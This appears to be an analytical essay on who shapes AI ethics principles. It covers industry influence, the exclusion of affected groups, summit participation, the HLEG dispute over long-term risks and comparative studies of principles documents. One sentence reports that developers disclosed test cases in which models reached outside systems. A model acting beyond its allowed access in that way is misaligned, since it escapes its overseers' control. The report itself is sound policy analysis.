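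Tucker and colleagues point out that other scientific bodies disclose more. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database. The World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and in reports, and the UN's climate panel keeps the forms confidential but has a standing committee review them. Tucker and colleagues want the UN's AI panel to publish every member's declaration, with a conflict-of-interest committee and rules on when members must step aside. They also propose pooling donations so that no single government funds a particular piece of work. They disclosed their own ties. Dignum sat on the HLEG and later on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, and the magazine that published the article has received grants from the Omidyar Network.

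A stronger accusation followed on 25 September. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026), published in the British newspaper Byline Times, reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, companies the panel had assessed. According to the headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest in response. These ties are less direct than Floridi's, because the donors funded the companies rather than the other way round. How much they matter depends on what a donor still owns. Someone who gave money to OpenAI when it was only a non-profit received no shares, but someone who invested in Anthropic owns part of the company and gains if governments regulate it lightly. Published declarations could help readers tell these cases apart, but the UN's disclosure rule only requires members to declare their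 interests and does not commit the UN to publishing those declarations.

The UN gives a firmer assurance of the panel's independence from governments. Its FAQ says the panel's findings are not subject to UN review or approval. Before the UN created the panel, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested letting a separate advisory council review the annual report, to balance scientific independence with political legitimacy. Tucker and colleagues still thought it unclear whether governments could filter the panel's work, as they do when they approve the climate panel's summaries line by line.

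A panel that excludes company staff can still rely on company evidence. Tucker and colleagues observe that the UN report warns against relying on developers to assess their own systems, yet bases its own claims about AI's abilities largely on evidence from developers and people close to them. This strengthens the case for consulting companies, though not necessarily for letting them help decide what the data mean. Their data will shape the conclusions whether or not they attend, and if they do attend, others can at least question them about it.

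### When a profession gains from ethics

Experts can have interests that no funding declaration would reveal, such as the standing of their own profession. After the HLEG and an older EU advisory body, the European Group on Ethics, had produced general principles, experts in individual industries negotiated how to turn them into usable guidelines. *Solving AI ethics?* (Gamerdinger and Willers, 2025) examines this process in the insurance industry through interviews and internal documents.

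Gamerdinger and Willers found that the way the EU had organised the work favoured one professional group, whose members could claim both technical and ethical expertise. By "solving" AI ethics for insurance, the group also strengthened its own position in the industry. They call this "instrumentalization from below". Accusations of ethics washing usually concern politicians or companies, but here the beneficiaries were the professionals who did the detailed work.

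The study also suggests that expertise can't settle every question. Insurers use data to predict who will make a claim, so a more accurate model might lower one customer's premium and make cover unaffordable for another. Experts can measure that effect, but customers and the company have conflicting interests in whether to accept it, and Gamerdinger and Willers doubt that an expert process organised by industry can resolve such conflicts. They studied only one industry, though, and the profession's gain doesn't prove that its guidelines were bad.

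### Influence outside the main group

Companies can also influence policy without a seat in an expert group. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy about how companies do this. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, which means steering officials towards some issues and away from others, and 13 mentioned direct advocacy. Ten mentioned academic capture, the effect of industry money on research, which is close to Abdalla's worry about the HLEG. Nine mentioned control over the information that policymakers receive. These are the experts' perceptions, and the interviews can't measure how much each route changed policy.

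The fourth route also follows from companies' expertise. If only companies know how their systems work, they can choose what to disclose. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models shows how easily a host can make this worse. The Commission appointed 13 experts to draft the code from September 2024, and about 1,000 participants could comment in plenary sessions and workshops. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, found that the companies developing the models had also been invited to dedicated workshops with the working group chairs (Euronews, 2025). The groups concluded that this gave technology companies a structural advantage and weakened the rules for advanced AI.

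The Commission had good reason to talk to these companies separately, since the code would regulate them and they knew the most about what it would require. But in a separate workshop, nobody else can challenge what they say.

Many company experts also sit on the committees that write technical standards, which turn principles such as fairness or robustness into tests that a product can pass. Corporate Europe Observatory reports in *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025) that experts representing corporate interests make up 56% of the national committee on AI standards in France, 50% in the United Kingdom and 58% in the Netherlands. All three shares exceed industry's share of the HLEG. Standards need engineers, and many of the best work for companies, but deciding how many errors a facial recognition system may make is also a judgement about the people it will misidentify. Civil society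 organisations make up 9% of the members of JTC 21, the European committee that writes AI standards.

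## The case that the people affected are missing

Cutting the number of company seats does not by itself bring in workers, consumers or patients. Australia's 2024 expert group had no members from companies, unions or consumer groups. Many campaigners and trade unionists therefore think the main fault is the absence of the people who will live with AI systems, rather than the presence of industry. Those absent include employees whose managers use software to rank them, welfare claimants, school pupils, and most of the population of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

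### What affected people know

People affected by an AI system may notice faults that its makers miss. A lender can check that its model is accurate overall and still not see that the model turns down reliable borrowers from one district. An advice centre in that district would probably hear about the rejections quickly.

Unions and campaigners made this argument before the Bletchley summit in 2023. The TUC, the federation of British trade unions, coordinated an open letter with the campaign groups Connected by Data and Open Rights Group. More than 100 signatories joined them, including Amnesty International and Consumers International, according to the British Safety Council's *Working people should have say in AI*. They pointed to harms that were already happening, such as algorithms dismissing workers and lenders profiling applicants by postcode. Verdict reported that they wanted those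 most affected to have an equal seat at the table. The summit dealt mainly with the most capable models rather than these harms. The guest list may not be the reason, though, since the British government probably chose the subject before the guests.

Ghana's national AI strategy for 2025 to 2035 makes education its first pillar. In *Education-Centered Critical Policy Analysis of AI*, Nyaaba, Bugri and colleagues (2026) compared the strategy with what schools would need to carry it out. They found it strong on AI literacy, youth skills, rural outreach and data in local languages, but weak on training new teachers, guidance on assessment, rules for disclosing AI use and safeguards for children. Teachers deal with these matters every week, and research they cite found that school students had their own concerns about surveillance, fairness and consent. But the study analyses the finished document,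 so it can't show that involving more teachers in the drafting would have filled the gaps. A ten-year national strategy also leaves much of the detail to later plans.

Even if affected people know things that experts don't, a host could learn these things without giving anyone a seat, by commissioning interviews, holding hearings or reading complaints. A researcher who has interviewed 200 dismissed workers may know more about dismissal by algorithm than one union official does. So affected people's knowledge is a good reason to consult them, but a weaker reason to let them decide.

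### Consent to the rules

A second argument is about legitimacy and doesn't depend on what affected people know. Someone who writes AI principles has to judge which risks are acceptable, for instance whether catching welfare fraud justifies profiling everyone who claims benefits. If the people who bear such a risk have no part in the decision, the rule lacks legitimacy, even if it is sensible.

Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, apply this argument to international AI governance. They work at the Global Network Initiative, which brings technology companies together with human rights groups and academics, and at a research centre at National Law University Delhi. They say that more than 80% of the world's people live in the "Global Majority", meaning roughly Africa, Asia, Latin America and other regions outside the rich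 West. They want the people AI affects most to have an equal seat and "an opportunity to write the recipe".

One objection is that governments already speak for their citizens. Voters can remove a minister who agrees to a bad text at the OECD, but they can't remove the director of a campaign group. Trade unions are a partial exception, since their members can usually vote their leaders out. The objection is fair for committees of elected governments. It is much less persuasive for a body like the HLEG, whose members answered to no electorate, or for people whose governments don't hold free elections. It doesn't apply to citizens of countries that had no delegate.

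Principles documents can shape binding law, which weakens the objection that nobody needs to consent to them because they bind nobody. The European Commission built five of the HLEG's seven requirements into its proposal for the AI Act, which is binding. By the time a parliament votes on a law, it may be working with categories that an appointed group chose years earlier.

### Who shaped national strategies

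The same sectors tend to be missing from national policy. Radu (2021), in *Steering the governance of artificial intelligence*, analysed AI strategies that governments released between 2017 and 2019. The study traced relations between public and private bodies from drafting to the creation of new oversight institutions. According to Nyaaba and colleagues' summary, government, academia, industry and technical experts were more visible in these processes than civil society, end-users and marginalised communities.

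This fits the membership lists of the period, including the HLEG's. But the finding covers only visible participation in the early strategies, and a ministry may have spoken to a patients' group without mentioning it. Radu has since written a wider comparison for the World Bank, which the Blavatnik School of Government's *The Global Landscape of National AI Strategies* (2026) announced in August.

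### Which countries wrote the principles

Few lower-income countries took part in writing the best-known principles. The HLEG's members were overwhelmingly European, which is unsurprising because it wrote for the EU. The states with delegates in AIGO were nearly all OECD members, and the OECD has no members in Africa or South Asia. When the G20 agreed principles based on the OECD's in June 2019, India, Indonesia and South Africa accepted a text that their officials had not helped draft in AIGO.

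UNESCO, which drew its experts and negotiators from around the world, is the main exception. But the United States had left UNESCO at the end of 2018, so the country with most of the largest AI companies had no vote on the text.

Including more governments also doesn't ensure that the people they govern are represented. In the UNESCO talks, Russia and Iran were the states that raised concerns about protecting whistle-blowers. A worker in either country who wanted to expose a dangerous AI system was better served by the experts' draft than by their own delegation.

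### Paris and New Delhi

The French and Indian governments, which hosted the AI summits after Bletchley and Seoul, promised wider participation. Both made inclusion a theme and hosted many more people than Britain had.

| | Paris, February 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | More than 1,000 | 600,000 recorded |
| How people got in | Invitation | Open to the public |
| What was closed | Governments' meeting on the second day | The day of the prime minister's speech, to civil society |
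| Countries backing the declaration | 60 | More than 90 |

The attendance figures are rough. They come from *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026), a Brookings Institution commentary, which gives 100 participants for Bletchley, while the British government's list has 120 organisations. The New Delhi figure includes members of the public as well as invited guests, so it is a poor guide to how many people had any contact with the officials who agreed the declaration.

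To prepare the Paris summit, France set up working groups and a steering committee with members from several sectors. Hickok and colleagues say that the working groups had "variable impact" and that access to the main summit was restricted. Konstantinos Komaitis was harsher in *At the AI Action Summit, bragging rights for hosts* (2025), written for DFRLab, a research lab at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. Komaitis says that civil society organisations found it extremely difficult to get a ticket, and that governments didn't deal directly with other participants on the first day, met behind closed doors on the second, and alone supplied the input for the final communiqué. These accounts can both be true if the working groups influenced the programme and the projects announced in Paris but not the wording of the communiqué.

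Others were more satisfied, at least with the geographic balance. New America's *An Inside Look into the Paris AI Summit* (2025) collected the views of three people from civil society. Laura Kupe, who helped run an official side event on trustworthy AI in lower-income countries, saw similar efforts at the highest levels of the summit and noted that South Africa, India, Brazil and Nigeria had endorsed the declaration. Faisal Lalani agreed that the organisers had included these countries, but wanted them to have proportional representation in the long term and more commitments that they initiated. Nicolás Grossman thought the summit had missed an opportunity to address the global inequalities that AI is making worse. The International Trade Union Confederation said in a statement published by Scoop, a New Zealand news site, that workers and their unions must be involved in decisions about AI.

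The New Delhi summit gave civil society a much larger role. It was the first of the official summits not to require an invitation. The Indian government set up working groups and expert engagement groups, and put sessions run by civil society on the main agenda. At one side event, Hickok and colleagues brought together more than 400 people from universities, civil society, companies and governments.

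The organisers still did not admit civil society on the most important day, the fourth, when heads of state and senior executives attended and Prime Minister Narendra Modi spoke. Hickok and colleagues report this, and Alanoca and Okolo relay the same complaint from Alondra Nelson, a former head of the White House science office. Nelson made it on a panel in the last session of the last day, in what Alanoca and Okolo describe as a far-off room. She also noted that the summit coincided with the Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan, which kept some people away.

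Hickok and colleagues describe a "participation paradox", in which organisers increasingly invite civil society to speak but rarely let it set agendas or make decisions. They also blame the way the summits are run, since there is no permanent secretariat, each host invents its own procedure, and campaign groups often learn late how they can contribute. This is harder on a small organisation in Nairobi than on a company with government affairs teams around the world. According to Alanoca and Okolo, the next summit, in Geneva in 2027, may be even harder to reach because of visa problems and the city's high costs.

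These critics were mostly participants who wanted more influence, so their disappointment is unsurprising. Some also saw gains. *Behind the Velvet Rope* (2026), by Mozilla, a non-profit that campaigns for an open internet, complained that the organisers had kept many top sessions "for the few", but found the debates in New Delhi encouraging, with more attention to language, bias, jobs and online safety than at earlier summits. Hickok and colleagues likewise credit the host with moving the discussion towards the needs of lower-income countries, and the declaration with emphasising wider access to AI resources. They criticise the declaration for falling short on human rights and for including no way to track whether countries keep their voluntary commitments.

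### Dublin

The International AI Summit in Dublin on 14 October 2026 is a different case because the Irish government did not convene it to write principles. Ireland was chairing the Council of the EU, where member states' governments negotiate laws. The Irish Presidency's *International AI Summit* describes an event about competitiveness, with examples of AI used in healthcare, manufacturing and food production, and promises leading figures from government, regulation, industry and research.

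Carolan (2026), in *At Ireland’s AI Summit, Tech Industry Dominates as Civil Society Sits Out*, counted the speaking slots on the official agenda for Tech Policy Press, a non-profit publication:

| Speakers | Slots |
|---|---|
| Companies and business groups | 37 |
| Irish government | 4 |
| European Commission | 3 |
| Trade unions | 1 |
| Civil society | 0 |
| Academia | 0 |
| Total | 45 |

Business had 82% of the 45 speaking slots. Five of the six companies that had signed the White House accord two weeks earlier were due to speak. A panel on AI and patient care had speakers from three large drug companies and an Irish firm that uses AI to discover peptides, but no patients or health authorities. An event meant to promote investment has good reason to feature executives, and a speaking slot is not comparable to a seat in a drafting group. But Ireland was also chairing negotiations on changes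 to EU digital law, including data protection law, and senior EU officials were in the audience.

The rest of the audience is unknown. Attendance was by invitation only, and Carolan reported five days before the event that the guest list was not public. The Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *First look at speakers for International AI Summit 2026* (2026) projected 1,500 delegates, including chief executives, investors, public sector leaders and media. Carolan, who attended, saw mostly middle-aged policy professionals, so officials may have made up a larger share of the audience than of the speakers.

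The organisers had plenty of notice of the complaints. In April the Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission (IHREC), a public body, wrote to the official responsible, asking for fundamental rights to be part of the programme (*Letter to the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment*, 2026). IHREC's follow-up on 15 June, *Human rights and Equality Considerations in the International AI Summit 2026 Programme* (2026), said that the commission had received no reply. In July the Financial Services Union (2026) called for trade union speakers. In early September the Communications Workers' Union (CWU) announced a two-day counter summit and noted that the government's event still had no worker representatives (*GSG 26-26 Workers’ AI Counter Summit*, 2026).

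The organisers then added the single union slot. Carolan's report from the day, *Riverdance Inside, Protestors Outside at Ireland’s Big AI Branding Bash* (2026), says they did so after members of the Irish parliament challenged the minister at a committee hearing. The unions' public criticism probably prompted that challenge, but the change required pressure from people to whom the minister had to answer. The speaker, from the Communications Workers' Union, shared a ten-minute slot with Technology Ireland, an employers' group.

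Ireland launched the Dublin Declaration on Trustworthy, Safe and Sovereign AI at the summit, although the summit's job was not to write a principles document. Boran (2026), in *The Dublin Declaration says there's safety in independence*, reports that the signatories pledged to "reduce critical dependencies" on others for AI. The signatories were states, though Italy and Spain did not sign. Ireland's AI minister signed it and then introduced the keynote speaker, the president of Microsoft. Governments had presumably settled the wording before anyone spoke, so the speakers' list can't explain what the declaration contains.

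Governments issued a further text, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), on 10 November. Its opening credits policymakers, researchers and AI companies with laying the groundwork for cooperation, and mentions citizens as people to protect.

### Consultations, large groups and seats for show

Hosts can answer the charge of exclusion by saying that anyone could comment. The Commission, UNESCO and the Australian government all held public consultations, which reach far more people than a committee can hold. But commenting takes time and knowledge of the process, which favours organisations with policy staff. A warehouse worker with a complaint about shift-scheduling software is unlikely to express it as an amendment to a paragraph on human oversight. The drafters also decide which comments to use.

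Defenders of small groups also argue that large ones draft badly. The drafting histories partly support this. CAHAI handed its drafting to smaller groups, and UNESCO's negotiators needed three extra weeks. A handful of executives and officials, by contrast, seem to have produced the White House accord in about a week. But UNESCO did finish, and its text covers far more than the accord.

Size also doesn't explain how a host divides the seats it has. The HLEG grew well beyond its planned size, yet civil society got only a few seats. Dublin could have given five of its 37 business slots to patients, academics and campaigners without making the day longer.

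Campaigners' own allies raise the most awkward objection to their case, which is that a seat without influence can make a process look representative while changing nothing. Metzinger and Coeckelbergh, the HLEG philosophers, came to believe they had served this purpose for the Commission. The Communications Workers' Union was wary of "token representation" in Dublin, according to Irish Tech News. The worry is an old one in planning and local government. Nyaaba and colleagues cite Sherry Arnstein's 1969 distinction between token participation and participation that lets affected groups influence decisions. Invited speakers can also face limits on what they say. Alanoca and Okolo write that the AI for Good summit, run by the UN's telecommunications agency, censored Abeba Birhane, a critic of the industry and a member of Ireland's AI Advisory Council.

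Refusing to attend has drawbacks too, because a group that stays away can't object at the meeting and may never learn what the others agreed. Whether attending is worthwhile depends on whether groups like these have ever changed a text, which is hard to prove. Proof would require a draft from before the group intervened, the group's own proposal, and a later draft that includes it.

None of the best-documented cases meets that test. The HLEG added a section on conflicts between principles after consultation requests for one, but the commenters included a think tank opposed to strict regulation as well as campaigners, so the change cannot clearly be credited to civil society. At UNESCO, the university teachers' request led to no recorded change. CAHAI comes closest, because Access Now and Homo Digitalis contributed to or reviewed parts of its feasibility study and had a chance to change the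 text before it was final. The committee's charts do not show which sentences they wrote or changed.

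## The case for inviting safety researchers, and the objections

People who have been harmed by an AI system can describe what happened, or ask a union or an advice centre to do so, but nobody can give such an account of a harm that hasn't happened yet. A government could therefore hold a meeting with every affected group that never discusses severe risks from advanced AI, such as help with building biological weapons, or systems that their operators can no longer control. This is the main argument for inviting safety researchers too.

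### Why others may not raise the risk

The argument is that other invitees have little incentive to raise catastrophic risks. A union official answers to members who are losing shifts this year, and a consumer group answers complaints about products already on sale. A company that warns that its next model could be catastrophic alarms its customers and invites regulation. Officials rarely raise these risks either. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them?* notes that policymakers tend to dismiss such concerns as overblown, even though prominent scientists have voiced them since at least 2014.

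Some companies do warn about the risk, which weakens this argument. In May 2023 AI executives joined more than 100 professors in signing a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. But companies' warnings may be self-serving, since they make the companies' products sound powerful and can lead to rules that only large firms can afford to follow. Independent safety researchers could help a host judge whether such warnings are sound.

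What they would contribute is often less dramatic than the word "extinction" suggests. Avin and Belfield, in *Response to the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence*, sent the HLEG comments on its draft guidelines from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. They didn't mention superintelligence, and they criticised the "robot apocalypse" as a story with obvious shortcomings. They asked the group to keep robustness and safety as stand-alone requirements, since nobody would call a bridge trustworthy unless it was both reliable and safe. They also listed methods that they thought the draft had missed:

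- red teaming, in which security experts attack their own organisation's system to find its weaknesses
- confidential channels for reporting vulnerabilities
- protection for whistleblowers
- a risk assessment before researchers publish sensitive results
- monitoring of inputs such as hardware and data, much as governments monitor nuclear material

The group merged robustness and safety into one requirement, but its final guidelines recommend testing by "red teams". This is stronger evidence of influence than anything on record for the campaign groups. However, red teaming was already common in computer security, and someone else may have suggested it too.

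### The passage on long-term risk

Thomas Metzinger, the philosopher who also worked on the red lines, co-wrote the HLEG's one passage about more distant dangers. He had raised similar concerns in Brussels before the group existed, in a lecture at the European Parliament in October 2017. His *Towards a Global Artificial Intelligence Charter* grew out of that lecture and calls for an EU ban on research that aims to create artificial consciousness.

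The version in the HLEG's *Draft Ethics Guidelines* of December 2018 was much milder. Under the heading "Potential longer-term concerns", it admitted that these were "by their very nature speculative" and that their probability might be very low. It argued that the harm could in some cases be very high, so Europe should keep the concerns in view and invest in reducing the uncertainty about them. It proposed no ban and no rule. Footnotes explained three examples:

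| Concern | The draft's reason for worry |
|---|---|
| Artificial consciousness | Conscious systems could suffer on a large scale, and some might need rights |
| Artificial moral agents | Systems that act on their own moral judgements could undermine human responsibility |
| Self-improving general AI | Each generation could build a stronger one and lose its alignment with human values, however careful the designers were |

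The draft called the passage "highly controversial" among the members and asked the public for comments. Klöver and Fanta report that Virginia Dignum, who works on responsible AI, and the philosopher Luciano Floridi then threatened to withdraw from the group if the concerns stayed in the document. Nathalie Smuha also mentions this threat in her account of the drafting.

Klöver and Fanta write that the section disappeared completely except for a hint in a footnote. That goes slightly too far. The final guidelines kept a short paragraph under the same heading, which says that the concerns call for regular assessments. But the examples moved into a footnote, and the explanations of why they might be dangerous went, as did the call for investment. The footnote says that "some consider" artificial general intelligence, artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents, superintelligence or transformative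 AI to be examples of long-term concerns, which it describes as "currently non-existent". It adds that "many others believe these to be unrealistic". (Klöver and Fanta quote a slightly different wording, probably because their article was translated from German.)

In a newspaper article excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Metzinger complained that the guidelines "ignore long-term risks". Häggström quotes him as saying that the real substance on such risks "has been destroyed".

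Adding safety researchers to the group might not have saved the passage. The members worked by consensus, so two well-known academics could get it cut by threatening to leave, whatever the other 50 thought. More safety researchers would have helped only if they had been willing to make the same threat or to write the dissenting opinion that the rules allowed.

### Why the objectors thought it unrealistic

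Floridi had set out his position before he joined the group. In his 2016 essay *Should we be afraid of AI?*, whose subtitle calls true AI "utterly implausible", he urges readers to "stop worrying about sci-fi scenarios" and concentrate on AI's actual challenges. He gave his reasons at greater length in *Ultraintelligent Machines, Singularity, and Other Sci-fi Distractions about AI* (2022).

Floridi's main argument is that "could" has a weak sense and a much stronger one. Superintelligence could appear in the weak sense that the idea contains no contradiction, which is also true of a teapot orbiting the sun. An earthquake could happen in Japan in the stronger sense, because there is evidence for it. Floridi saw nothing in computer science that made superintelligence even remotely plausible, and thought that current systems had no more intelligence than an abacus. He also warned against projecting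 trends forward, since growth that looks exponential can level off. As an example, he used a joke from *The Economist*, which had calculated from past growth that turkeys would be as big as people within 150 years.

He also called such speculation "irresponsibly distracting" and "a rich-world preoccupation" when 2.2 billion people lack safely managed drinking water.

Metzinger and Floridi agreed on more than the threat to withdraw suggests. Metzinger conceded that the scenarios were very unlikely, and Floridi accepted that humanity would be in deep trouble if a superintelligence appeared. They disagreed about whether the probability was low or negligible. If it is low, the size of the harm can justify some attention, as the draft argued. If it is negligible, Floridi's comparison applies, and the same reasoning would have people carry a wooden stake in case they met a vampire. Neither side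 could measure the probability in 2018, so both relied on judgement.

Dignum's reasons are harder to determine, and the best guide is a book she published seven years later. In *The AI paradox*, Dignum (2026) devotes a chapter to superintelligence and argues that the more AI can do, the more it brings out what is irreplaceable in people. Kirkus Reviews describes the book as a reassuring answer to fears that AI will overwhelm society. In an interview with the Carnegie Council, she rejected the idea that AI is inevitable, because people decide what to build and who benefits. This suggests that she objects to stories in which machines, rather than the people who own them, decide what happens. That view is still compatible with warning about what those people might build.

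Outside the group, the Center for Data Innovation also wanted the passage removed, calling the concerns "closer to science fiction than science". It quoted a robotics executive who thought a scientist was as likely to accidentally build Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films, as the space station from Lego. If the group kept the passage, the think tank wanted a matching section on unforeseeable long-term benefits. Both academics and advocates of light regulation therefore opposed the passage, but the only members reported to have threatened to leave over it were academics.

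### Bletchley and the International AI Safety Report

Safety researchers gained a place at government meetings four years later, when the British government made severe risks the main subject of the Bletchley summit. Eight of the 120 organisations it invited work mainly on such risks. Their number fell at Seoul, but by then Britain had set up a more lasting route for them, the International AI Safety Report, which assesses the evidence on what advanced AI can do, what risks it poses and how to reduce them. The report gives officials who negotiate principles a shared account of the science, though it doesn't set out principles itself.

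Governments and researchers have separate roles in the *International AI Safety Report*. The UK government describes an expert advisory panel that advises the chair on the content and whose members promote the findings in their own countries. Thirty states each nominate one member, as do the UN, the OECD and the EU. The government describes the 30 as the states invited to Bletchley, though Chile and Mexico were not on its list of confirmed attendees.

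By July 2025 the states and organisations had filled 31 of the 33 seats. Sorted by the job beside each name, the panel looks like this:

| Main job | Members |
|---|---|
| National governments and public bodies | 16 |
| The EU, the OECD and the UN | 3 |
| Universities and research institutes | 6 |
| Companies | 2 |
| Hard to place | 4 |
| Not yet nominated | 2 |
| Total | 33 |

One of the company members is Hiroaki Kitano of Sony, a former deputy chair of Japan's council on AI principles. Four members are hard to place, including South Korea's nominee, who is listed with the same job title as Nigeria's, probably because of a copying error. No member is listed under an organisation that works mainly on severe risks. A state that nominates its own official or chief scientist gets someone who can take the findings back to ministers but may not know the research.

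The safety expertise comes from the writers, whom states don't nominate. The British government appointed Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, as chair, and he leads a team of independent researchers who have the final say on the text. Some work for safety organisations, while others study subjects such as bias, privacy or the labour market. This arrangement protects the report from the line-by-line bargaining that changed UNESCO's draft, but it gives the chair a great deal of influence, and Bengio had already signed a public letter calling for a pause in AI development.

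The team published an interim version in May 2024, before the Seoul summit, and the first full report in January 2025, before the Paris summit. The second edition came out in February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit. The first full report covered fake content, biased decisions and job losses as well as loss of control, and said that experts disagreed widely about how likely loss of control was. The HLEG's footnote also recorded a disagreement, but without the evidence readers needed to judge it.

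### Did severe risks crowd out present harms?

Before the Bletchley summit, the TUC coordinated an open letter criticizing the British government's plans. The letter called the summit a missed opportunity and "a closed door event, overly focused on speculation" about remote existential risks from systems built by the same companies that wanted to shape the rules.

After the Center for AI Safety's statement, an essay in the American magazine Noema similarly argued that a focus on a rogue superintelligence could distract regulators from mass surveillance, disinformation and military misuse, and that work on these problems would also help against the longer-term ones. Philosophers call this the distraction argument. According to *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk*, it has had a lot of media coverage but little rigorous academic treatment. The sceptics named in the paper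 include Timnit Gebru, a well-known critic of the large AI companies, and Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta. Campaigners may make the argument to get attention for workers and minorities, while companies may make it to avoid rules on their most advanced models.

The argument depends on scarcity, and public concern may not be scarce, because someone who reads about one danger of AI may become more worried about the others. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, argued for discussing severe risks and present harms together. But a two-day summit has limited hours, so every session on loss of control takes time from topics such as dismissal by algorithm. The letter's complaint is therefore a strong criticism of Bletchley's agenda but a weaker reason to keep safety researchers out, since the government could have invited the same eight organisations to a summit with a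 broader programme. The UK government did invite some groups that work on present harms, such as the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League.

Some campaigners have since moved towards a middle position. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) says the organisation takes long-term risks seriously, but objects when superintelligence gets outsized attention while highly capable models already need urgent regulation. AlgorithmWatch still concentrates on present or near-future harms.

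### Ties between safety groups and AI companies

The letter also hinted that companies gain when governments discuss distant risks, and links between safety researchers and AI companies make this suspicion harder to dismiss. Avin and Belfield drew most of their advice to the HLEG from a 2018 report on the malicious use of AI. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who were among its authors, worked at OpenAI at the time and later helped found Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded Avin and Belfield's research centre and was a member of the HLEG, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021.

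These links don't show that the advice was wrong, and monitoring hardware or protecting whistleblowers would burden AI companies more than help them. But a safety researcher whose institute depends on an investor in Anthropic is less independent of the industry than a host might assume. Hosts could ask safety groups for the same declarations of interests that critics want from academics with Google funding. They would also need to define a "safety" seat, or a company could fill it with someone from its own safety team.

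### What has changed since 2019

The HLEG grouped very different ideas in one footnote and reported that many members found them all unrealistic. Events since then have affected each idea differently.

General AI has changed the most. The December 2018 draft stated that "all current AI is still domain-specific" and that scientists and engineers had to specify its targets precisely. That was accurate then but is plainly out of date now. Companies sell single models that write software, analyse contracts and prove theorems, and anyone can give them instructions in ordinary language. Developers also use these models, under human supervision, to help build the next ones. This is a step towards the unsupervised self-improvement that the draft described, and many members would probably have called it fanciful at the time.

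Loss of control has also become less hypothetical since Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI disclosed cases in which their models reached outside systems during tests. No machine took over anything in these cases, but they show that a system can act in ways its developers did not intend, and affect others, without being conscious or superintelligent. This fits Floridi's own view that AI has separated the ability to act from intelligence, though it counts against his conclusion that the danger lay only in people's stupidity or malice.

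Superintelligence does not exist, but companies are openly trying to build it. A scientist writing in Asia Times said that what was once science fiction had become "a concrete engineering goal". The scientist had signed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, the signatories include five Nobel laureates and the two most cited scientists of all time.

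Signatures measure opinion, not risk, and opinion remains divided. The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* contrasts the signatories with Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who had criticised Amodei's warnings. It notes that the 2023 letter asking for a pause did not affect the industry's pace. Still, "unrealistic" is no longer a fair summary of expert opinion on general AI or superintelligence.

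The sceptics' case has held up better on artificial consciousness. According to the draft, there was no widely accepted theory of consciousness. There still isn't one, so nobody can show that a current system is conscious or that a future one will be. Whether AI systems can be moral agents is also disputed. Current models can discuss ethics and refuse requests, but whether this counts as making their own moral judgements depends on how one defines the term.

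Metzinger's side also misjudged the future. The passage placed all three of its examples in "the very distant future" and called for little more than continued attention.

The EU has since written some of these risks into law and guidance. The introductory text of the AI Act mentions problems of human control and models that copy themselves among the risks of the most capable systems. The Act's code of practice asks developers of these systems to assess the risk of losing control of them. Bengio, a safety-minded researcher, chaired one of the working groups that drafted the code, and so had a leading role in writing about a subject that the HLEG had reduced to a paragraph and a footnote. His role doesn't fully explain the change, because EU lawmakers had already put these risks into the Act after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 forced them to deal with general-purpose AI.

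## Do documents differ according to who wrote them?

Critics of industry seats, campaigners for affected people and advocates of safety research disagree about who is left out, but all assume that a different group would have written a different text. Palladino's study gives some reason to doubt this, since members of the HLEG from every sector already used much the same vocabulary. One way to check is to collect many principles documents and see whether those from companies, governments and non-profits differ. Most researchers who did this used texts from 2016 to 2019, so their results describe the first wave.

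### Agreement on the headings

The best-known comparison, by Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), covers 84 documents, 88% of them released after 2016. Governments and intergovernmental bodies issued 26, companies and their alliances issued 23, and a federation of trade unions issued one. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena sorted the contents into 11 principles. No principle appeared in every document, but five appeared in more than half: transparency (73 documents), justice and fairness (68), avoiding harm (60), responsibility (60) and privacy (47). Solidarity appeared in six.

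Other researchers got similar results with different samples. Hagendorff (2019), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, found privacy, accountability and fairness in 17 of 22 guidelines. Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues (2023), in *Worldwide AI ethics*, read 200 documents from 37 countries in five languages and identified 17 recurring principles. Their top five largely match those of Jobin and colleagues, with reliability and safety added. Nearly two thirds of the 200 documents date from 2017 to 2019.

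Corrêa and colleagues also compared documents by type of author. The most common principle was transparency in government documents (89.5% included it), reliability in company documents (87.5%) and fairness in documents from civil society groups (88.2%). These figures don't show how much the sectors differ, because each covers only that sector's most common principle. Governments, for example, could have included fairness almost as often as transparency.

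*Global AI Ethics Documents* (Schiff, Laas and colleagues, 2022) reviewed ten comparisons, each covering between 3 and 84 documents, and reported that most found some agreement on principles. This seems to suggest that it matters little who is invited, because a company, a ministry and a campaign group would all have included transparency and fairness anyway.

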